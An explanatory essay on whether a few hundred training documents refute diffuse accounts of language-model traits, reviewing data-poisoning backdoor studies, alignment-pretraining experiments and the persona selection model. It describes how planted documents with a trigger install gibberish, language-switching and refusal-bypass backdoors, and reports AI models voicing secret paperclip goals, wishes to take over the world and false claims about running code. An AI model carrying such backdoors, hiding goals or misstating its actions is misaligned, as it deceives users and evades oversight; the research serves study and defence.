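# Do small numbers of training documents refute diffuse explanations of language model traits?

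## How training text shapes a model, and what is in dispute

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, using an enormous collection of writing. Most of a model's opinions and manners come from this writing, but researchers disagree about how. One explanation attributes a model's broad traits, such as honesty or a tendency to flatter, to the combined effect of very many documents, none of which matters much alone. Two lines of experiment appear to be evidence against it. In one, about 250 planted documents gave models of very different sizes the same hidden behaviour. In the other, further training on machine-written documents gave already trained models false beliefs, beliefs about themselves, or a goal they did not disclose. Whether these findings refute the explanation depends on what each finding is about, which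 is hard to see without some idea of how training works.

### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model receives the opening of a document and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and web forum conversations as typical material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training run at the Allen Institute for AI, including the data for every stage. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, and about three quarters of the tokens come from web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz page.

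The next stage is midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised text mixed with some general text, and usually shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 99.95 billion tokens from 236 million documents, with a heavy emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering. Much of that text was machine-written.

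Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a score, based for example on whether a mathematical result is correct, determines which answers become more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

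That figure already rules out the crudest view, that every token has the same influence no matter when it appears in training. A comparatively small amount of text, in the right form and late in training, turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The dispute is about much smaller amounts, hundreds or thousands of documents, which in some experiments are scattered through pretraining.

### What one document does

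Take a recipe page with the sentence "bake the cake at 350 degrees". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program scores the prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gave "350" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that point is about 0.5. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program then computes the gradient, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and moves each parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

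θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice the program averages over a batch of documents before each step. Then it goes on to the next batch, and all that remains of the recipe is a minute change in the parameters, which makes "350" slightly more likely after words like those.

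Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works out how a training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. To a first approximation, the change is the product of the learning rate and three terms. Similarity measures how far the model's predictions on the two examples depend on its parameters in the same way. The prediction gap is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the actual text in the training example. Normalisation depends on the model's current prediction for the other example.

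Training on a recipe changes a model's predictions about other recipes far more than its predictions about contract law. When the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, training on that token changes little. Documents of equal length can therefore differ greatly in effect. An early page with an odd oven temperature can change the model a good deal, while the ten-thousandth page with the usual temperature changes almost nothing.

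Corpus size does not appear in Ren's expression. Other documents affect the same predictions through their own training steps, which may push those predictions back, push them further, or leave them unchanged. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't settle whether a document's influence shrinks as the corpus grows.

### Triggered behaviours, beliefs and broad traits

The effects of training text on a model can range from narrow to broad. A backdoor is a narrow effect, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. For example, an assistant might reply in English unless the prompt contains one odd phrase, which makes it switch to German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) stress in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.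 Their measure of precision requires that similar-looking phrases not set off the behaviour either.

A belief affects more of a model's outputs than a memorised sentence does. Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) require more than repetition of the sentence before they count this as belief. The claim should generalise, so that the wrong temperature turns up when the model writes code for a smart oven or estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. It should also survive challenge and the model's own scrutiny, and the network's internal activity on it should resemble its activity on true statements. "Belief" here describes behaviour and internal structure, and does not assume experience. Even a deep belief of this kind affects only responses to prompts where oven temperatures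 are somehow relevant.

A broad trait shows up across unrelated prompts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) treat it as a behavioural disposition, and acknowledge that the field uses "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably and has not defined any of them precisely. In their running example, someone asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and a model with an "evil" disposition recommends keeping the money and returning the wallet empty. This counts as a broad trait only if the model behaves similarly on unrelated prompts, for example by also padding a reference letter with lies and telling a landlord to hide the damp.

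The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and some of the evidence that is hardest to classify falls near them. For example, a model might learn from documents that AI systems of its own kind deceive their users, which is a belief, judging by its content. If the model then starts deceiving users about topics as different as wallets, letters and damp, the belief also functions as a trait.

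### Count and share

Let D be the number of documents in a corpus and N the number of a particular kind, such as pages that give the wrong oven temperature. The share of such documents is N/D. Within a single corpus, it doesn't matter whether one quotes the count or the share, since either can be calculated from the other. But if the corpus grows, the same count becomes a smaller share.

Ettinger and colleagues released two versions of their pretraining mix, the full one and a smaller sample for cheaper experiments, and these serve well for a calculation. Put the same 250 documents into each:

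| Corpus | D | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample mix | 104 million | 0.00024% | 104,000 |
| Full mix | 3.87 billion | 0.0000065% | 3.87 million |

The count is the same in both rows, but the share falls by a factor of 37. Keeping the same share in the full mix as in the sample would take about 9,300 documents instead of 250. The last column shows why the choice of measure matters for security. Earlier research on poisoning, which means planting documents to change what a model does, usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, and Souly and colleagues cite 0.1% as an example. At that rate, attacking a large corpus would take millions of documents, which hardly anyone could place.

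Training corpora grow with model size. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. If the influence of a set of documents depends on its share of the corpus, a fixed number of documents should have less effect on larger models.

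Developers often plan as though a source's share of the training data determines its effect. The Olmo 3 team specified its mix in percentages and saved small sources, even valuable ones, for midtraining because they might have no effect at the scale of pretraining. This is a sensible practical judgement about skills such as mathematics, but it doesn't show that dishonesty or distrust depends on share in the same way.

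The document is a rough unit, because document counts are comparable only when the documents are roughly similar in length. In its announcement of the 250-document result, the AI company Anthropic says that an attacker who was certain of placing one web page could make the page longer.

### The question

If a fixed number of documents (N) is enough to produce a behaviour at every training set size (D), is an explanation based on shares of the training text false for all behaviours, false for only some, or unaffected?

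Proportional exposure is the thesis that a kind of text influences a model in proportion to its share of the training data. It implies that the effect of 250 documents falls 37-fold between the two corpora above. If the effect is the same in both, the thesis is wrong about that behaviour.

The diffuse account is a looser thesis. It holds that broad traits come from the combined statistical influence of many documents, none of them decisive, and it doesn't strictly require that influence to add up in proportion to each document's share of the training text. But its appeal comes from the idea that a model is distrustful because it was trained on more distrustful text than trusting text, which is a claim about relative amounts. Gradient descent also applies the same arithmetic to every document, so anyone who accepts that the number of documents governs backdoors but holds that shares govern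 traits needs to explain why the two should differ.

Three positions have formed around this.

The diffuse account attributes a model's broad traits to its pretraining text as a whole. One example is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns many characters during pretraining and post-training refines one of them into the assistant.

Opponents start from the fixed count and argue that a small number of documents is enough to produce a trait, whatever else is in the training text. They conclude that explanations based on the documents' share of that text are mistaken.

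According to the intermediate view, the findings show that the diffuse account applies only where a lot of training text bears on the same prompts. On this view, the model's responses to those prompts still depend on the text as a whole, but a few documents are enough to shape its responses where there is little other relevant text.

The original result was about backdoors, and applying it to traits is an additional step in the argument. Anthropic left open whether the pattern would hold even for more complex backdoors or larger models.

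### What could count against a diffuse account

A theory that no single document is decisive can easily be made to fit any evidence. The obvious test is to remove a document, retrain the model and measure the difference, which statisticians call the leave-one-out effect. Nobody can do this for each of billions of documents, and the results would settle little anyway. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports two standing criticisms of the measure: random variation between training runs disturbs it, and it tends to miss the effects of documents as a group. If 250 near-copies of one page jointly cause some behaviour, removing any one leaves 249 that still produce it, so each copy appears to have no effect. Finding no effect from single documents therefore can't distinguish a behaviour with 250 causes from one with 250 million.

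Removing a group of documents from the training text makes a better test. Sindlinger and colleagues, who study grammar and facts in small models, train one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the documents that carry some property. They then check whether only the first model has learned the property. For grammar, they test, for example, whether the model assigns a higher probability to "There are few cars" than to "There are all cars". The design requires a property that specific documents carry and that a filter can pick out. Sindlinger and colleagues call this an idealisation, since a model may also assemble a property from indirect evidence.

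Broad traits fit those conditions badly. No filter finds every page that teaches something about honesty, for example. If a trait remains after filtering, the diffuse account may be right, or the filter may have missed relevant documents. It would be much more informative if removing a small, identifiable set of documents made a broad trait disappear, because the diffuse account would then be wrong about that trait.

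Researchers can also study the effect of adding text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) estimates mathematically, without retraining, how much more probable a given output would become if one more sequence were added to the training set. An influence of 1 means the added sequence would multiply the output's probability by e, about 2.7. In poisoning experiments, researchers measure the effect of adding a whole block of documents by training a model on them.

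One difficulty with adding text is that it may only bring out something that was already there. Work on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, has a related problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates the stage at which the habit emerges from the contribution of the training data. A trait that first appears in post-training may still come mostly from pretraining.

The strongest evidence against a diffuse account would therefore be a finding that a few hundred documents shift behaviour across many unrelated prompts with no trigger present. The same number of documents would have to remain sufficient as the amount of text bearing on those prompts multiplied, and earlier training must not have already given the model that disposition. A backdoor that works at every corpus size meets the requirement of a constant number, but it lacks breadth because it is designed to act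 only when its trigger is present.

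## The view that traits come from many documents

The best argument for the diffuse account starts from what next-token prediction rewards. Suppose the training text includes a million passages in which a company is about to replace an AI system, and in 60% of them the system resists. The model gives resistance a probability q. If p is the actual fraction, the average loss at that point is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

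which is smallest when q = p. A prediction of 0.6 costs 0.67 on average and a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.98, so training pushes the model towards 0.6. Adding 250 passages in which the system cooperates would lower the best prediction from 60% to 59.985%. No single passage matters here, only the balance between the two kinds. A real network only approximates this ideal, and it also has to handle openings that occur nowhere in its training text. Still, the arithmetic explains why someone might expect a model's dispositions to mirror the balance of what people have written.

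### From simulators to personas

The pseudonymous writer janus developed the idea in a 2022 essay on language models as simulators. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 fitted badly with the usual picture of an advanced AI as an agent with a goal, because it would write as a desperate smuggler or a careful scientist, depending on the prompt. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that move according to those laws. The laws of physics have no goals, although some animals governed by them do. On this view, goals, knowledge and honesty likewise belong to the simulated characters. The network learns regularities that all the texts jointly imply, rather than copying any particular author, so it can produce people and situations that no document describes.

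That essay was about models that continue text, and it explained less about why an assistant has a character that stays much the same across conversations. Another pseudonymous writer discussed the assistant in *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025). When developers first asked a model to play a helpful AI assistant, its training text contained no such character. According to the summary of the essay in *Jan's Shortform*, the model had to invent most of the character, because the system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and the early training for helpfulness constrained it only lightly. Later models had more to draw on because their training data included text about the earlier assistants.

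In a reply to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist wrote that most, perhaps all, of an assistant's noticeable qualities come either from choices people made early on, possibly without much thought, or from models filling in what nobody had specified. In the same reply, nostalgebraist complained that public writing about AI describes in great detail how an AI might harm people but hardly describes what a good one would be like.

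If models use such writing to fill in the assistant's character, warnings about AI could help cause the behavior they describe. Alex Turner named this hypothesis "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. Here, a misaligned AI system is one that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments on nostalgebraist's essay. He imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of AI risk in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or about a factor of four. He argued that post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure and therefore determines which persona users meet. In another comment, Sam Marks doubted for similar reasons that keeping adversarial material out of public view would do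 much to prevent AI risk.

janus's answer in the same thread is close to a definition of the diffuse account. The example was Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose conversations spread widely online and so ended up in later training data. janus didn't expect one influence of this kind to decide whether a model turns out aligned, but thought that many of them in aggregate might.

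Eight months later, Marks co-authored the persona selection model, the most explicit version of the account. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to janus and nostalgebraist, among others. They first explain why prediction should produce characters. In a story, for example, a woman might ask a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what he wants and what he is hiding. A network that predicts millions of such texts ends up with a large repertoire of personas, from which post-training selects the assistant.

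The theory makes predictions about fine-tuning. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and they expect training to make the assistant more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses the idea compactly:

P(character | response) ∝ P(character) × P(response | character)

Pretraining sets P(character), the probability of each character before post-training. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest assistant starts out four times as likely as a deceptive one. If a deceptive character is nine times as likely as an honest one to give a certain response, one update on that response changes the odds from 4:1 in favour of honesty to 9:4 in favour of deception.

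Marks and colleagues consider the literal Bayesian reading of fine-tuning somewhat too strong, partly because post-trained models show preferences that pure text prediction gives no reason for. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, one that the assistant likes and one that it dislikes. The model continued the user's words with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically produced each outcome about half the time.

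The starting weights in the formula are the diffuse part of the theory, because the accumulated text of pretraining determines them. But a small amount of text can outweigh them if one character would be much more likely than another to produce it. The persona selection model therefore doesn't imply that a trait must follow the share of text that displays it.

### Human ancestors and paperclips

Some of the evidence for this theory is what assistants say about themselves without being asked. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which ran a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

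Developers have no obvious reason to train for these behaviors. Marks and colleagues argue that they arise because the model builds the assistant out of personas from pretraining, most of which are human. The sugar example fits the diffuse account especially well, because people write "our ancestors" in a very wide range of texts and no small group of documents seems responsible for the habit. Sample conversations that people wrote for post-training may also contribute, though they are unlikely to explain the blazer example.

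The researchers intervened more in the paperclip example. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, a half-sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model finished the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a common character in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. They conclude that the model, which had learned that the assistant is an AI, drew a plausible secret from the AI characters in its pretraining text.

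This is convincing evidence of where the paperclips came from, but weaker evidence of a disposition, because the researchers' half-sentence had already given the assistant a secret goal and many human readers would finish it the same way. Marks and colleagues also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a wish to take over the world and maximise paperclip production, which is harder to dismiss. Neither observation shows how many documents were needed to teach the paperclip story. It appears in a great many, but a few might have been enough.

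Studies of the networks' internal activity have the same limitation. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in that activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Other researchers compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that under 1% of the internal features they could identify were specific to the post-trained version. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may be better at detecting reused features than new ones. Even taken at face value, these findings show that pretraining provides the material for the assistant, but they don't show how much text of a given kind it takes to change the result.

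### Changing what a model reads about AI

Finding that out requires training models on different text and comparing them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, at a scale few groups outside the large companies attempt. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The models were designed to differ only in their training text about AI.

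The baseline model was trained on the ordinary corpus. For a second model, the researchers used a list of banned terms to remove text about AI. Some terms were enough to exclude a document on their own, such as the names of AI companies or of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced what was removed by repeating documents that had passed.

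The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of tokens in both stages. One model's documents show AI systems behaving badly when the stakes are high, and the other's show them behaving well. The documents include news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The two sets total 14.9 million documents, or about 7.5 million per model, which is 30,000 times the 250 documents used in the backdoor experiments.

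Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned option. In a typical scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. A language model wrote the questions from source material on AI safety. The researchers had generated matching documents for 2,671 questions, most of them based on articles and blog posts, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, so these questions test whether the effect extends to scenarios that the documents weren't written for.

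The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the models after post-training, with instructions on how to answer but no system prompt.

| Model | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, post-trained | Textbooks, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
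| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The filtered model is the most direct evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, since Tice and colleagues added nothing and the rate of misaligned choices still fell by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But they preferred to delete too much rather than too little, and the filter also caught neutral technical writing and a podcast transcript that mentioned conflict between intelligent species only in passing. The difference could therefore come partly from losing text about AI in general.

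The aligned documents had a much larger effect, and it was just as large on the textbook questions. So the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. It is less certain whether it acquired a broad trait, because both sets of questions concern an AI facing the kind of choice that safety researchers write about. Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test. The base model with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the baseline, but post-training removed most such differences. The models hardly differed on the five standard dimensions of personality, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. The researchers suggest that the documents' effect on general personality may be fairly narrow.

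The post-training results also bear on Hubinger's objection. All four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning, on about 2.15 million conversations, and the same preference training. Afterwards, the model with aligned documents still made misaligned choices less often than the baseline on the article questions, 13% of the time against 35%. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9% for the model with aligned documents, 34% for the baseline, 28% for the filtered model and 21% for the model with misaligned documents. Fine-tuning on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, made up of Python code and multiple-choice questions, left the rates roughly unchanged.

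Post-training didn't overwhelm the effect of the earlier text, at least in this experiment. But the post-training was light by the standards of commercial developers and included no reinforcement learning. Its safety examples mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, whereas the test was about AI systems that deceive or seek power. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had far more training overall but not this special set of documents, chose the misaligned option on 15% of the same questions, so more thorough training may achieve about the same result without those documents. The aligned documents also didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

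### Where proportionality fails

These results support the idea that text about AI influences how a model behaves as an AI. They fit badly with proportional exposure.

One problem is that the timing of documents may matter as well as their number. Tice and colleagues trained further models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, about 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion. The base model's misalignment on article questions fell to 6%, slightly lower than with the full amount. After post-training, however, the midtraining-only model improved less than the model trained on aligned documents throughout. Without a system prompt, its misalignment was 24%, and it achieved about half of the other model's improvement. With the prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, its misalignment was 14%, and it achieved about four fifths of the improvement.

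A defender of proportional exposure could reply that later text affects a model more, and that a document's influence depends on its share of recent training. One variant seems to support this. The researchers trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Its misalignment fell to 1% with aligned documents and rose to 74% with misaligned ones.

But giving more weight to recent documents can't reconcile the thesis with the results for misaligned text. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout and the model trained on them only in midtraining had the same synthetic documents in midtraining, but the first had already been trained on another 5 billion tokens of such documents. If those earlier documents had any weight in the expected direction, the first model should have ended up at least as misaligned as the second. Instead, the first scored 51%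 and the second 67%. The first model's misalignment fell sharply near the start of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They did only one training run per condition, so chance may explain some of the 16-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Equal amounts of text also had very unequal effects. When included throughout training, aligned documents lowered the rate on article questions by 36 points, while misaligned documents raised it by 6 and had no effect on textbook questions. The looser diffuse account can reasonably explain this. The web has many stories about dangerous AI but few about AI systems that resist temptation, so the aligned documents were newer to the model, and training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest off. Tice and colleagues add that many of their aligned documents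 describe the harmful option before the AI rejects it, which may teach the difference between the two better than leaving out the harmful option would.

However, familiarity can't fully explain the asymmetry, which shrinks when the documents are added late in training. Misaligned text added 22 points in midtraining and 29 in the extra phase at the end. If the model had already learned all it could from such text, late documents should also have had little effect.

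The kind of document matters too. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. This lowered misalignment far less than the 500 million tokens of aligned documents used in midtraining, even though it was more text. The researchers suspect that stories spend most of their words on plot and scenery, and that the aligned documents resemble the test questions more closely. Whatever the reason, the share of "positive text about AI" is a poor predictor of its effect unless the kind of text is also specified.

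Oddly, after post-training, the model trained with extra misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the baseline, 27% against 35%, and less often than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research in which exposure to undesirable behaviour during pretraining made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But models that read the misaligned documents only in midtraining, or only in the extra phase, chose the misaligned option about 45% of the time after post-training, clearly more often than the baseline. A theory based only on the share of misaligned documents would have to assign the same kind of text opposite effects depending on when the model reads it.

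Tice and colleagues didn't vary the number of documents and their share separately, so their results don't show which is the better measure. Their four main models had corpora of nearly the same size, and the corpora with synthetic documents contained nearly the same amount of them. To separate the measures, one could put the same 7.5 million aligned documents into a corpus ten times as large, where their share would be about 0.1%, and compare the result with 75 million documents in that larger corpus. If both models behaved equally well, the smaller number would be enough and the share wouldn't matter in that range. Tice and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether a fixed quantity is enough, citing the 250-document result. They also note that their models came close to their final misalignment rates early in midtraining, so a much smaller amount might have worked.

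### How strong a claim

Writers who say that a model's character comes from its training text as a whole may mean any of three things, and the evidence that could refute each one is very different.

The universal claim is that everything a model learns, including backdoors and facts about oven temperatures, depends on the share of the training text that teaches it. One behaviour that depends on a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus, is enough to refute this claim.

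The trait claim applies proportionality only to broad traits that arise in ordinary training, where nobody has planted anything. For example, how distrustful a model is would depend on the balance of distrustful and trusting text in its training data. A backdoor that takes a fixed number of documents to plant, whatever the size of the training set, doesn't contradict this claim.

The aggregate claim is that many documents contribute to a broad trait and none is decisive. This is the diffuse account without proportionality. The uneven results of the alignment experiment are all compatible with it. It is also much harder to test, because showing that a few hundred documents can produce a trait wouldn't show that so few produced it in an ordinary model.

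None of the main proponents defends the universal claim. janus's 2022 essay comes closest, since a perfect predictor would reproduce every frequency in its training text, including rare ones. But this describes an ideal predictor, and the relevant frequencies are those within a given context, which can differ enormously from a document's share of the whole corpus. On alignment, janus made only the aggregate claim and gave documents unequal weight, arguing that the traces earlier chatbots leave in the training data influence later models more than any particular discussion does.

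The most we can attribute to nostalgebraist, too, is the aggregate claim. The complaint about lopsided writing concerns relative amounts, but the same account also gives a large role to a few early decisions by developers, which are concentrated rather than diffuse causes.

Marks and colleagues think a model's repertoire of personas comes from many documents in aggregate, but they attribute the choice among those personas mainly to post-training. They also expect documents that describe the assistant to change it directly. They cite a model that answered in German as "Pangolin" after training on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. They leave open how completely personas explain an assistant's behaviour.

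The trait claim is closest to the starting hypothesis of Tice and colleagues, who suspected that models become misaligned because descriptions of AI are mostly negative. That hypothesis is about the overall balance of descriptions. Their experiment led them to the more modest conclusion that text about AI in pretraining affects how aligned a model is, and that adding good examples works better than removing bad ones.

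## The case that a small fixed number of documents is enough

Early experiments on poisoning during pretraining couldn't have refuted the universal claim, because they measured planted text as a percentage and kept the corpus the same size. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They planted text in 0.1% of the tokens, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. They then lowered the percentage for the simplest attack, in which a trigger makes the model write gibberish, and found a clear effect down to 0.001%.

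In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. An attacker might therefore need 0.001% of the tokens, or a million tokens regardless of corpus size, and the result supports both equally. Only testing corpora of different sizes can show which is right.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish attack but kept the number of planted documents fixed as the corpus grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the optimal amount, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

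A planted document started like an ordinary text, then came the trigger, and after it several hundred random tokens.

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the i-th token. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the writer had picked each token from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity is low for fluent text, where each word makes the next fairly predictable, and high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is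 noticeably degraded by then.

The attack failed in every model with 100 planted documents and succeeded in every model with 250, where it raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked in the largest model even though the planted share was 22 times smaller than in the smallest.

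If the share decided the outcome, the number of documents needed should have risen 22-fold as well. The smallest model needed more than 100, so the largest should have needed more than 2,000. But with only three document counts tested, the final results alone would not reveal an increase from just over 100 to 250, so "near-constant" is fair but "constant" would be too strong.

The smallest model, which had the largest share of planted text, was the least affected by 250 documents. In Anthropic's charts, its final rise in perplexity was about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents the difference disappeared, and the final rise for all four sizes was between about 355 and 460. These values fluctuate a lot during training, so their exact order may not be meaningful.

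The charts also show when the backdoor appeared. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500. By that point, the run with 250 had processed twice as much ordinary text as the run with 500. This comparison is a small test of whether the share of planted documents matters, with model size held constant.

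The numbers of planted tokens also agree with the earlier work. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million planted tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues found no effect with 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and a strong one with 420,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used different documents and measured the effect after post-training.

### Is it the corpus or the model?

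The main runs are confounded because the models grew along with their corpora, and larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues note. Suppose the effect depends on s × N/D, where s is how much a model learns from one document and N/D is the documents' share of the corpus. If s is 22 times as large in the 13-billion-parameter model as in the 600-million-parameter one, it exactly cancels the 22-fold fall in the share. Then 250 documents would work at every size even though proportional exposure held for each model separately. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation is quite likely.

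The runs with half and double the data address this directly, because only the corpus size changes. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 planted documents at all three corpus sizes. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it appeared after about 100 to 200. If the share of planted documents determined the outcome, each model would have needed four times as many on its largest corpus as on its smallest.

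One could still object that proportional exposure is about the strength of a document's push on the model, and that gibberish appears whenever the push exceeds some threshold. A push could then become four times weaker and still be strong enough. But the failures with 100 documents rule this out, as becomes clear when one works out the shares from the average length of a planted document, 1,680 tokens:

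| Model | Corpus | Planted documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 6 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million | 24 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 20 billion tokens | 100 | 0.00084% | No |
| 2 billion | 80 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00053% | Yes |

At both model sizes, the larger share failed and the smaller one succeeded. No threshold on the share can produce that order.

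A narrower version of the confound remains. With model size fixed, the corpus varied only fourfold, and only in the two smallest models. A model that has trained for longer is also a better model, so it might learn more from each planted document for that reason alone.

Souly and colleagues ran another experiment relevant to this last possibility. They took three copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The three had been saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (about 73 billion to 298 billion tokens). They trained each copy on ten batches made up entirely of planted documents, with the same learning rate. All three learned the backdoor about equally fast and had a high attack success rate after four batches. So the amount of earlier ordinary training made little difference to how readily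 the model learned the backdoor.

This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers wanted a second behaviour that changed the output in a specific, orderly way, because gibberish is a breakdown of the output. A language switch is also easy to score, and the scoring doesn't favour more capable models.

The ten batches are weak evidence that shares don't matter, though. The planted documents came in one block, so they made up 100% of recent training in all three copies, and anyone who thinks a document's influence depends on its share of recent text would have expected the same result. Another Pythia experiment is better evidence against that view. Starting from the copy halfway through training, Souly and colleagues mixed planted and ordinary documents for 300 steps, at rates from 0.1% to 5%. A run at the lowest rate needs 50 times as much text as a run at the highest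 to reach the same number of planted documents, but once it reached that number, its attack success rate was about the same. The number of documents therefore predicted the result even when their share of recent text varied 50-fold in a single model.

### Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues repeated the test in supervised fine-tuning, with a backdoor closer to what an attacker might want. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. As the total number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed to install the backdoor hardly changed.

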